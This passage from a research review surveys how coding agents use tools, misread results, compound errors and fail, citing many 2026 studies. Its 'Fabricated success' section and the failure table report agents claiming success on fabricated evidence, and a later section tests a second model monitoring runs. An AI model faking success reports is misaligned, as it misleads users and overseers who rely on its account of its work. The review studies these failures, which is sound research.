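| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | $0.09 / $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | $0.34 / $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | $2.33 / $1.11 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | $3.14 / $1.72 |

In the Nemotron family, the smallest model needed the tools and the largest did better without them, at less than half the cost. The largest model could combine several operations in one command. The smallest often called tools it had learned in training that the harness no longer offered.

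Mistral-Medium-3.5 had the best score of the four with the full set of tools but scored 23 points lower with only bash, so a strong model can still benefit from more than a shell. Almost a third of its bash-only runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1.2% of its runs with the tools. The full set also included the linter and other checks on edits, so the table compares whole interfaces rather than the tools alone. On terminal tasks, Mistral did better with only bash.

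The choice of tools affected cost more than success rate in two widely used commercial agents. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI on 100 SWE-bench tasks and on computation tasks. They compared three setups for each agent: its normal tools, bash with read-only tools, and code execution only. Success rates stayed within three points of each other. On the SWE-bench tasks, the code-only setup cost 20% less than the cheapest alternative with Codex and 14% more with Claude Code, though the Claude Code difference was not statistically significant. The researchers consider the edit tool the only one of Claude Code's file tools whose function is awkward to express in bash.

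Many harnesses now rely on bash and an editor. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) uses a harness with fifteen tools across all model families, but each model typically uses just those two. The type of editor varies by model family. Anthropic's models are given string replacement on SWE-bench, while OpenAI's GPT models tend to use their own patch format. This fits the earlier finding from general tool use that models can do worse with a call format they did not learn in training.

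### Handing the work to helper models

Even with a standard editor, one model has to explore the code, decide on a change and write the edit in an exact format. *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives two of these jobs to helpers that each start with a clean context. The Viewer receives a file path and a question, such as where the program checks passwords, and returns only the relevant lines. The Editor receives a path and an instruction in plain English and makes the change.

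The researchers ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times, with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini as both helpers. The baseline had bash and a string-replacement editor.

| Set-up | Tasks solved | Edits without format errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.9% | 93.4% | $243.70 |
| With Viewer | 70.3% | 94.3% | $225.00 |
| With Editor | 71.3% | 96.1% | $268.30 |
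| With both | 72.0% | 96.9% | $200.10 |

The gain in tasks solved is small but larger than the variation between runs. Three other models had more trouble with the standard editor and got the format right in only 76% to 82% of edits. The helpers raised this to between 94% and 96%, but the share of tasks solved rose by only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points on a subset of 100 tasks. Some models evidently still fail many edits, but fixing those edits removes only one of several reasons they fail tasks.

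The result also depends on which model serves as the Editor. With Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, only 68.6% of edits succeeded and the agent solved 68.5% of tasks, slightly fewer than the baseline.

With a Viewer, the main model relies on another model's judgement of what is relevant. In a separate test on 50 code changes, the Viewer left out 60% of the file but returned 93.8% of the lines that the developers had changed, which are the lines that matter most. The main model can see how many lines are missing and can ask again, but it can't tell from the excerpt whether the missing lines are important.

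### Cutting long outputs

Most tool results are short. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) analysed 600 runs with two harnesses and two models, and found median lengths of 118 to 286 tokens. The harness shortened only 0.92% of results, but 367 of the 600 runs contained at least one shortened result. The true share of shortened results may be higher, because the collection left out runs that reached their step limit.

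Harnesses shorten long results in several ways:

- They keep the beginning and the end. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) does this for outputs of 10,000 characters or more, showing 5,000 from each end, the number of characters removed and advice to try a narrower command.
- They save the full output to a file and show an excerpt with the file's location. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) uses this method for questions about large databases, so that the agent can search the missing part later.
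- They replace the output with a summary. Princeton NLP, the research group behind SWE-agent, documents an option in which a second model summarises outputs above a line limit and the harness adds a warning.
- They select the relevant part. Kovács (2026), in *Squeez*, trained a small model to return the shortest passage that answers a given question, copied word for word.

Each method limits what the agent can check. Keeping both ends of a test log usually preserves the number of failures, because the totals are at the end, but may lose the error message that explains one of them. A summary may leave out a skipped test or describe a result wrongly, and the model then has no original text to compare it with. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reduces command outputs of more than 100 characters to a tick and a line count, such as "312 lines of output".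 This shows that the command ran but, if it was a test suite, not which tests passed. For very long outputs, the harness also saves the text to a file.

*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a good reason to cut tool results. It reports that agents later used only 27% of the tokens in them. However, the researchers counted a line as used only if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a path or a number. An agent could rely on a list of 51 passing tests to say that nothing broke, but if it named none of the tests, the list would count as unused.

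Telling the model how to recover the missing text seems to help. In Kumar and Pandey's data, the agent's next action was a narrower query in 76.9% of cases when the notice of missing text included advice, and in 44.0% when it didn't. The second group had only 50 cases, and because the notices weren't randomly assigned, other differences may explain part of the gap.

Saving the text helps little if the agent never retrieves it. Fan and colleagues gave their models a tool for retrieving old results that the harness had removed from the context. With a context of 128,000 tokens, the models called the tool less than once per hundred tasks, and it did not improve accuracy.

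Researchers can also lose tool output to truncation. *Harness or Model?* (2026) tried to measure the effect of lowering an output limit from 100,000 to 30,000 bytes, but the logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result, so the researchers could not tell whether the lower limit had ever cut any output.

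## What tool results do for accuracy

A language model can write a plausible description of a file it has never opened. With tools, an agent can instead base its statements and decisions on what it observes, which researchers call *grounding*. How much grounding improves accuracy depends on what the agent can verify from each tool result.

### What an observation can settle

A tool result settles a question only if different answers would have produced different results. In the `date_range` example, the weekly report lacked its last day. The function might have stopped early, the report might have dropped its final row, or the data for that day might have been missing. The agent called the function directly and got 6 March as the last date, which showed that the function stopped early. The call did not rule out a second fault in the report, because that would not have changed the function's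 output.

When a Python program crashes, it prints a *stack trace*, a list of the function calls in progress at that moment. The trace shows where the program failed, but often not why. If a program crashes because a customer's address is missing, the trace ends at the line that tried to use the address. The mistake may be in the code that should have saved the address, which finished running long before. Similarly, a search can show that a name occurs in a file, but not that the file is the right place to make a change.

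The model has to infer whatever the tool results leave out. Tool results therefore protect against invented facts better than against wrong conclusions drawn from true ones, and the original ReAct experiments showed this pattern.

### Fewer invented facts, more loops

These experiments used factual questions rather than code. Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The search tool was deliberately weak and returned only the first five sentences of a page. For comparison, they deleted the actions and observations from the worked examples in the prompt, so that the model answered by reasoning alone.

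On FEVER, ReAct reached 60.9% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for reasoning alone. True and false claims in FEVER may differ by one small detail, so looking up that detail is valuable. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored slightly lower than reasoning alone, at 27.4% compared with 29.4%. A version that acted without writing thoughts scored about two points below ReAct on both benchmarks.

The researchers then read 200 HotpotQA runs, 50 with correct answers and 50 with incorrect ones from each method. The incorrect runs failed for these reasons:

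| Cause of failure | ReAct | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Reasoning errors, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | Not applicable |
| Right answer, but not in the expected wording | 29% | 28% |

The two methods failed about equally often, so these shares are roughly comparable. In the failed runs, the model using ReAct did not invent facts, but it got stuck in loops more often and had trouble recovering from unhelpful searches. Among correct answers, 6% of ReAct's relied on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for reasoning alone.

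Combining ReAct with reasoning alone worked best. In one version, the model answered each question 21 times by reasoning alone and switched to ReAct if no answer came up at least half the time. This raised FEVER accuracy to 64.6%. The reverse order, which started with ReAct and fell back on the most common answer from reasoning alone, scored 35.1% on HotpotQA.

Tools probably matter more for code than for these questions, because training may supply facts about a famous person but can't supply the contents of a private repository.

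### Do the thoughts between actions matter?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubt that ReAct works for the reasons its designers gave. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game used in the original ReAct paper, where the agent finds and moves household objects. They changed only the worked examples in the prompt. One version put all the thoughts in a single passage before the first action. Another replaced the thoughts with placebo text unrelated to the task.

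| Model | Standard ReAct | All reasoning first | Placebo thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus | 56.6% | 50% | 30% |

All three GPT models did much better when the reasoning came at the start, and placebo thoughts worked about as well as real ones or better. Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's success depends on how closely the examples resemble the task. When both examples came from a different type of household task, no model solved more than 7% of the games.

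Their conclusion leaves out an exception, Claude Opus. Its drop from 56.6% to 50% amounts to four games out of only 60 and may be chance. But it succeeded in 16 fewer games with placebo thoughts, so the content of the thoughts clearly affected the performance of the model that did best with the standard prompt.

The experiment shows that thoughts don't have to alternate with actions, at least in this game. It doesn't test the value of observations, because in every version the agent saw the game's response to each action.

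*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested how models perform when they stop receiving new tool results. The models could solve abstract reasoning problems by writing and running programs. After a successful step, the researchers left the program and its output in the context but did not let the model run any more code. On the next step, the two models were right at most 0.4% of the time, even with three chances to reflect on and revise their answers.

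The sensitivity to worked examples probably matters less for current code-repair agents, which learn to use tools in training. There was an early hint of this in the ReAct paper, where ReAct was the worst of four methods for the smaller PaLM models with prompting alone, but the best after training on 3,000 runs.

For trained models, the timing of thoughts also seems flexible. *Second Thought* (2026) let DeepSeek-V4-Flash reason in parallel while it acted and waited for results. The model solved 52.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of industry-grade repairs, compared with 48.7% for the baseline. MiniMax (2025) found that letting its M2 model see its earlier thoughts raised the model's score only from 67.2 to 69.4 on SWE-bench Verified, but from 64 to 87 on a customer-service benchmark.

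Training a model to reason can matter far more. In *SHERLOC* (2026), agents used tools to find the code responsible for a bug. A reasoning version of Qwen3-30B found 74.0% of the correct locations on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 10.2% for the version without extended reasoning. However, 87% of the weaker version's attempts produced no valid output, so the gap mostly reflects its inability to follow the tool-use procedure.

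### Reasoning instead of looking

A model that reasons at length may also neglect its tools. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, use "overthinking" to mean relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They ran 19 models as agents on SWE-bench Verified and describe three forms of it:

- The agent keeps planning and makes little progress.
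- It issues several dependent actions at once, as if each had already succeeded.
- It stops because it has predicted the outcome, without checking it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 3,908 runs for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10, with no information about whether the fix had worked. Models with higher overthinking ratings solved fewer tasks. This is only a correlation. A weak model might both overthink and fail because it doesn't understand the repository.

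Longer reasoning did not in itself mean more overthinking. OpenAI's o1 had an average overthinking rating of 2.43 at high reasoning effort and 2.77 at low effort. It also solved more tasks at high effort, 29.1% against 21.0%, although the full set of runs cost $1,400 instead of $400. The problem is reasoning in place of observing, which a model can do in a few sentences.

The ratings also helped in choosing between attempts. When Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower rating, it solved 27.3% of tasks for $800. A random choice between the two would have solved about 21%.

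Switching o1 to its built-in tool calling had a much larger effect. At high effort its score rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, and its overthinking rating fell to 1.05. Less overthinking may explain part of the gain, but a familiar call format can also prevent other mistakes.

### A fixed procedure instead of a free loop

If observations are what helps, an agent may not need to choose its own actions. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, tested this with a procedure in which the model never decides what to do next:

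1. **Find the code.** The model sees the repository's folder structure and names suspicious files, and a text-similarity search suggests others. The model then narrows these down to functions and finally to places to edit. It does the last step four times, giving four sets of locations.
2. **Write patches.** It writes ten patches for each set, 40 in all.
3. **Choose one.** It writes up to 40 tests that try to reproduce the reported bug. The program runs them on the original code, keeps those that show the bug and picks the most common. It then filters the patches with the project's existing tests and this new test, and submits the most common patch that remains.

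With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (32.0%) at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% at $2.53. No open-source agent in the comparison did better than Agentless, though some were cheaper, and the best commercial agent solved 43.0%. The commercial agents had an advantage when the bug report gave no clue to the bug's location, which is when searching the repository freely is most useful.

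Agentless doesn't use the free loop, but it still depends on running code. When Xia and colleagues chose among the 40 patches by vote alone, they got 77 correct fixes. Filtering with the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction tests raised it to 96. Yet many of the reproduction tests were faulty. Of the 213 that showed the bug on the original code, only 94 passed with the developer's own patch applied. This did limited damage because Agentless ignores the reproduction test if every patch fails it.

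Later models did better with the same approach. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model specifically to write patches and tests for a fixed procedure of this kind. The model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified with 40 patches and 40 tests per task, the best result for a fixed procedure at the time, and 48.0% with one of each. After further training on about 5,000 agent runs, it solved 48.6% in a free loop with a single attempt per task. For this model, the free loop did about as well as the fixed procedure with one patch and one test. The fixed procedure gained the other 12 points by producing many patches and using tests to choose among them.

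The highest scores now come from free loops. In a chart that the programmer Simon Willison published, Claude 4.5 Opus solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified using only bash. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 with mini-swe-agent solved 56.0% of SWE-bench Lite. These models are much newer than those in the Agentless comparisons, so the scores don't show how much the loop contributes.

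Some systems combine the two designs. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) adds fixed phases around mini-swe-agent's free loop. It also runs the tests from each attempt on the patches from all the other attempts, much as Kimi-Dev does.

### "Repairing" code that has no bug

The reproduction tests gave Agentless an external sign of whether a patch worked. Without such a sign, a model has to judge from the code alone whether anything needs fixing. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) studied what happens when a model makes this judgment repeatedly.

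The study used 20 programming-competition problems and 40 submitted C++ programs for each, some correct and some faulty, typically about 40 lines long. In each round, the model received a program, was told that it might or might not contain bugs, and could change it. The next round started from the resulting program, with no record of earlier changes. The model saw no tests, but the researchers ran hidden tests on the program after every round.

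They measured two rates. The repair rate α is the probability that a faulty program becomes correct in one round, and the damage rate β is the probability that a correct program becomes faulty. The table gives α for runs that began with faulty code and β for runs that began with correct code, with the models' random sampling switched off:

| Model | How it edits | Repair rate α | Damage rate β |
|---|---|---|---|
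| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One small edit per round | 2.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Rewrites the whole program | 10.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | One small edit per round | 0.4% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rewrites the whole program | 1.9% | 9.9% |

With random sampling on, all the rates were lower, but damage was still more likely than repair.

Whether another round helps depends on how much of the code is already correct. If a share p of the programs is correct, one round breaks a share pβ and repairs a share (1 − p)α. The round therefore does more good than harm only if

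p < α / (α + β)

This threshold is about 7% when Gemini makes small edits and 38% when it rewrites whole programs. If an agent usually produces correct patches, asking it to look for more bugs without new evidence could easily make the results worse.

Some runs never converged on one version of the code. In one, Gemini changed a length calculation from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round. Both times, its explanation was a criticism of the new version, not the one being replaced. Such cycles were more common with small edits than with whole-program rewrites.

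Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity linked to its belief that code contained a bug. Suppressing this pattern stopped the model from editing. The correct programs all stayed intact, but none of the faulty ones were fixed, so suppression made the model less likely to edit without making it better at recognising bugs.

These rates probably overstate the danger for current code-repair agents. Both models are small and dated, and the prompt didn't explain what each program was supposed to do. Even an expert might not be able to tell whether `l - k` is correct without knowing the program's purpose. The experiment also had no comparison group with access to tests, so it can't show how much damage a failing test would have prevented.

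Current agents with tools seem to do much less damage. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) gave 15 agents 200 tasks in which they had to find and fix a bug in interactive software. The agents kept existing features working in 97.5% to 100% of tasks. They fixed the bug much less often. The best agent succeeded in 59.0% of tasks, and nine of the 15 succeeded in fewer than half. But every task contained a bug, so these results don't show how often the same agents would change code that was already correct.

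## How a wrong assumption spreads through one run

A false thought stays in a code-repair agent's context along with the true ones, and the agent can base later steps on it. Each of those steps may make sense if the thought is true, so none of them looks like a mistake.

Suppose instead that the agent in the `date_range` run opens `report.py` first and sees that the report gets its dates from `date_range`. It assumes that the function leaves out the end date on purpose, as Python's own `range` does, and changes the report to request one more day. When it runs the report, 7 March appears, and the existing tests still pass. Both results are consistent with the assumption. According to the function's description in `dates.py`, the list should include both dates, but the agent now has no reason to open that file. The bug is still in `date_range`, and a hidden test that calls the function directly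 will fail.

A tool result can correct a false belief only if the agent takes an action that would turn out differently if the belief were false. The belief makes such an action less likely because it affects where the agent looks and what it tests.

### One mistake makes the next more likely

In the simplest model of a long task, an agent gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps without an error is then pᵗ. At 99% per step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error.

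Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that accuracy per step can also fall during a task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error.

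To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied how many of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free history but did worse as the number of errors in the history rose, so context length was not the only problem. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a text full of errors is likely to continue with more.

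Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why. A code-repair agent has to use its earlier findings, so reasoning may protect it less.

Mistakes also cluster in real agent runs. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators labelled steps as correct or incorrect in runs on SWE-bench and on command-line tasks. On SWE-bench, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. On command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This doesn't prove that one mistake caused the next, because hard tasks produce more mistakes of every kind.

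At these rates, a series of wrong steps lasts only about 1.7 steps on average on SWE-bench and 2.4 on terminal tasks. But Rahman and colleagues do not count reading a file as a mistake, so an agent can take steps that count as correct while following a false belief. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the last step counted as correct.

### When thoughts, actions and results don't match

An agent can form a false belief during a run when it does something other than what it planned or misreads the result. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, looked for such mismatches in 120 runs, 40 each from RepairAgent, OpenHands and AutoCodeRover. AutoCodeRover searches for the faulty code and writes a patch without running tests. RepairAgent worked on Defects4J and the other two on SWE-bench Lite. About a quarter of the runs succeeded.

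The researchers labelled about 14,000 pairs of neighbouring elements, covering five kinds of link:

- from a thought to the action in the same step
- from a thought to the next thought
- from an action to the next action
- from a result to the next thought
- from a result to the next action

The table shows how often some of these links broke down, with successful runs first and failed runs second:

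| Problem | RepairAgent | OpenHands | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action doesn't match the thought | 0.8% / 1.4% | 1.0% / 3.5% | 0% / 4.8% |
| Action repeats the previous one | 5.3% / 11.3% | 0.5% / 1.3% | 0% / 7.3% |
| Next thought misreads the result | 4.0% / 3.3% | 2.8% / 3.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Result has no influence on the next action | 0.9% / 6.5% | 2.7% / 5.3% | 21.7% / 27.2% |

Agents misread results about equally often in successful and failed runs. The runs differed more clearly in how often agents took mismatched actions, repeated actions or left results unused. But each agent had only about ten successful runs, so a single unusual run can shift these percentages.

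A mismatch between an agent's plan and its action is dangerous because the agent may interpret the result as if it had carried out the plan. If it means to run the tests for a bug but runs unrelated ones, it may take a pass as proof of a fix. Of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs, 12 contained at least one mismatch, compared with one of its ten successful runs. Part of this difference arises because failed runs were longer, averaging 40 steps compared with 22 for successful ones.

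RepairAgent's attempt to fix Compress_13, a Defects4J bug, shows how one wrong assumption can prolong a run. At step 5, the agent wrote that its fix had worked and that all the tests had passed. It then tried to refine the fix but submitted an empty one by mistake. At step 6, it wrote that the previous fixes had not worked and that the bug was still present. Although it already had a correct patch, it continued until step 38.

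In another run, on the bug Cli_11, the harness reported that RepairAgent's last fix was empty. The agent misapplied the word "empty" to function arguments and looked for empty ones to change, instead of writing a non-empty fix.

Bouzenia and Pradel also sorted the actions into types, such as searching, writing a fix and running tests, and looked for common sequences of four actions. In successful runs, the agents alternated between gathering information, writing fixes and, where their design allowed it, testing them. Failed runs were more repetitive. RepairAgent, for instance, often wrote one fix after another with little investigation in between. It also began to repeat the thought that the last fix had failed and it needed a new one, without explaining the failure.

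Three patterns stood out as harmful:

- The agent repeats an action without using the result. All three agents repeated searches in this way.
- The agent writes several fixes without testing any of them. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover did this, but RepairAgent couldn't, because its harness tests every fix.
- The agent finishes without a meaningful test. OpenHands sometimes wrote a test to reproduce a bug but never checked that the test could detect it.

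The study doesn't show that these patterns cause failure. An agent may repeat itself because the bug is too hard for it. RepairAgent also used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those in current agents.

### The decisive error and the point of no return

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of runs with models from 2025. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs such as setting up software or configuring a server. These tasks go well beyond bug fixing, but the agents work in a similar loop.

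The researchers combined seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with three harnesses (OpenHands, mini-swe-agent and Terminal-Bench's own Terminus 2). They kept the 89 tasks for which they had runs from all 21 combinations. After removing incomplete runs, they had 610 successes and 1,184 failures.

For each failed run, annotators marked three points:

- The **decisive error** is the mistake that determined the failure. It need not be the first mistake in the run.
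- The **point of no return** is the step after which the agent never got back on course.
- The **first visible sign** is the first output that shows something has gone wrong.

In failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no return at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so agents often passed the point of no return in the first half of the run and continued for many more steps.

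The agent had a median of only one step to correct itself between the decisive error and the point of no return, even though the medians for those two points are five steps apart. The two results are compatible because the gap varied widely. It was zero in 39% of failed runs and longer than ten steps in 239 runs.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and `cd` into it. The search found nothing, so the command defaulted to the current folder, and `cd` stayed there without an error. GPT-5 took the empty output to mean that it was inside the repository. By step 6, which the annotators marked as the point of no return, it was building the site in the wrong folder. It wrote every page there without seeing an error. At step 23, Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

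Even when an error message appears at once, the agent can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Another task asked for a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with full permissions, and learned that it wasn't installed. It then ran this command:

`mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`

The only error in the output was again that `sudo` was missing. A shell runs the command after `&&` only if the one before it succeeds, so `mkdir` had created the folder. Gemini concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder, but it was using the account with full permissions and had never needed `sudo`. It built the shared folder under its own home folder instead, then checked the permissions there and found them correct. This final check relied on the same false belief as the work, so it couldn't expose the mistake.

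### What causes decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues assigned one cause to each decisive error:

| Group | Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of available information (57.9%) | False premise: acting on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misreading a command's output | 4.4% |
| | Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
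| | Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Missing knowledge | 24.0% |
| | Sound strategy, poor execution | 8.8% |
| Environment and other (9.4%) | External obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

In the first group, the agent could have avoided the error with information it already had or could easily have obtained. This group was the largest for all 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares from 44% to 80%. A more knowledgeable model would therefore not necessarily avoid most of these failures, because it would also have to check its assumptions.

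A false premise is not always clearly distinct from missing knowledge, though. Gemini's mistake about `sudo` counts as a false premise, but an agent that understood shell commands better might not have made it.

### Recovering from a mistake

In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered, so mistakes alone do not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while unsuccessful attempts to recover took 12.

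Visible signs of error were also about equally common, appearing in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with such signs, the agent responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs but 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap arises because the researchers counted responses in failed runs only if they came before the point of no return, and the first visible sign often came after it.

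After the point of no return, only 18% of the failed runs ended quickly. Zhao and colleagues classified each run by what the agent mainly did next:

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
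| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The agent wasted the most steps when it tried to repair the wrong problem. It detected that something was wrong but kept its false diagnosis, so each failed repair led to another based on the same diagnosis.

Newer models can also persist despite evidence that they should stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repair tasks with a fault added to the environment, such as a source folder that the agent couldn't change. Some of these faults made it impossible to continue without outside help. In 98.6% of runs with such faults, the agent gathered enough evidence to know this, on average after about 7.5 steps. It then made another 39 tool calls on average, and in about a third of runs it used up its whole budget of 80 steps, though the two GPT-5.6 models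 never did. These agents faced impossible tasks rather than misdiagnosed bugs, but the results show that a model may not act on evidence in its context.

How well an agent recovers also seems to depend on the task. Rahman and colleagues found that agents on software engineering tasks overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet solved 72% of the tasks in which they made one. On terminal tasks, agents noticed their mistakes more often but solved only 19% of such tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to failing tests and stack traces, which help an agent repair code even if it has missed the problem in its own reasoning. They call the comparison preliminary because of its smaller samples. If it holds, recovery is easier in bug fixing than Zhao and colleagues' results on terminal tasks suggest. The two studies drew many of their runs from the same public collection, so they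 do not independently confirm each other's findings.

### Fabricated success

In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated success at some point, claiming a result or a finished task based on false evidence. The table gives 15% because it lists only the main behaviour in each run. These are benchmark failures, so the 26% figure does not show how often users receive false reports.

Fabrication began at or after the point of no return in 84% of these cases, and in the median case it began exactly there. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure rather than a cause of it. That fits the cases in which an agent had already run out of workable ideas. But an agent that fakes a result may also stop looking for a real one, and annotators could then mark that same step as the point of no return. Both explanations are consistent with the timing.

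### Predicting failure during a run

If decisive errors come early, a second model might catch them while the agent can still recover. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run, without knowing the outcome, and judge whether it was already too late for the agent to recover. The test used 2,659 partial records from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

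The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it missed most failures. Given only the task's name, it identified 18.2% of the records that were past the point of no return, and this rose to 28.8% when it was also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before that point, so it mostly detected failures that had already happened.

The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. Detection of false premises rose from 15% to 32%. Obstacles in the environment were easier to recognise from the agent's behaviour alone, with a detection rate of 38% without the requirements and 42% with them.

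Models also struggle to locate mistakes in finished runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in failed runs on SWE-bench. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the same step as the human annotators 26.8% of the time.

### Testing the hindsight labels

A model's answer may differ from the human labels without being wrong. Zhao and colleagues' annotators knew that each run had failed and looked back for the cause. They could see that an agent never recovered, but not whether it could have. They also began from drafts by Claude Opus 4.6. Two people reviewed each failed run and agreed closely, but the shared draft may have made their answers more alike.

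In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) replaced this kind of judgement with a measurement. They took failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, restored the exact state after a given step and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates V(t), the probability that the agent succeeds in the steps remaining after step t.

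The loss at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t), where V(t) is the agent's chance of success after step t. Suppose an agent starts with a 60% chance of success, which falls to 50% after the first step, 10% after the second and zero after the third. The second step accounts for 40 of the 60 percentage points lost, so it is the decisive one.

The main agent was mini-swe-agent with the model Qwen3.6-27B. Shen and colleagues used only tasks it solved in two to six of eight attempts, because a failure on an almost impossible task has no informative turning point. They had 47 failed runs from 18 tasks, averaging 331 continuations per run.

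The measurements support the finding that agents often fail early. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. In most decisive steps, the agent only read something. In one run on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent had confirmed a spacing problem and was reading the relevant class. At step 6, it decided that the cause must be in a different class and ran a harmless file search. The success rate of continuations fell from 9 of 32 before that step to 0 of 32 after it.

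The hindsight labels did much worse. Four OpenAI models read the failed runs and marked the first mistake. At about two-thirds of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall. In the Matplotlib run, three of the models chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth chose step 49. A human annotator also labelled some of the runs, and the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten steps tested from that set.

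Many failures had no single turning point. In 30 of the 47 runs, no step accounted for half the total loss. On a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, for example, the agent's chance of success declined over about twenty steps while it pursued one wrong idea. Rahman and colleagues likewise found no single turning point in about 43% of their failed runs.

Shen and colleagues did not test Zhao and colleagues' labels. Shen and colleagues' results make it more plausible that agents often fail early, but cast doubt on any method that assigns each failure to one step and one cause. The 30.7% share for false premises is therefore less certain than the close agreement between annotators suggests. The measurements also have limits. In simulations, the full procedure found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time, and 31% of the continuations failed because they ran out of steps.

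The researchers also tried starting again with an empty context. They identified 30 runs in which, after an average of seven steps, a fresh start looked better than continuing. They then restarted each of those tasks eight times, limiting each attempt to the number of steps the original run had left. The fresh attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The gap is probably somewhat too large, because the researchers chose points where continuing had looked unpromising.

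## What happens when later work builds on an unnoticed mistake

A mistake can outlast the run that caused it. In the `date_range` example, the agent's fix made the hotel software charge for seven nights instead of six. Suppose nobody notices, and the next request is for a discount on stays of a week or longer. In a new run, the agent starts from the changed code and writes a discount that uses the number of nights from `billing.py`. Even if the new code is exactly what was requested, it gives the discount to guests who stayed six nights, because the number it uses is wrong.

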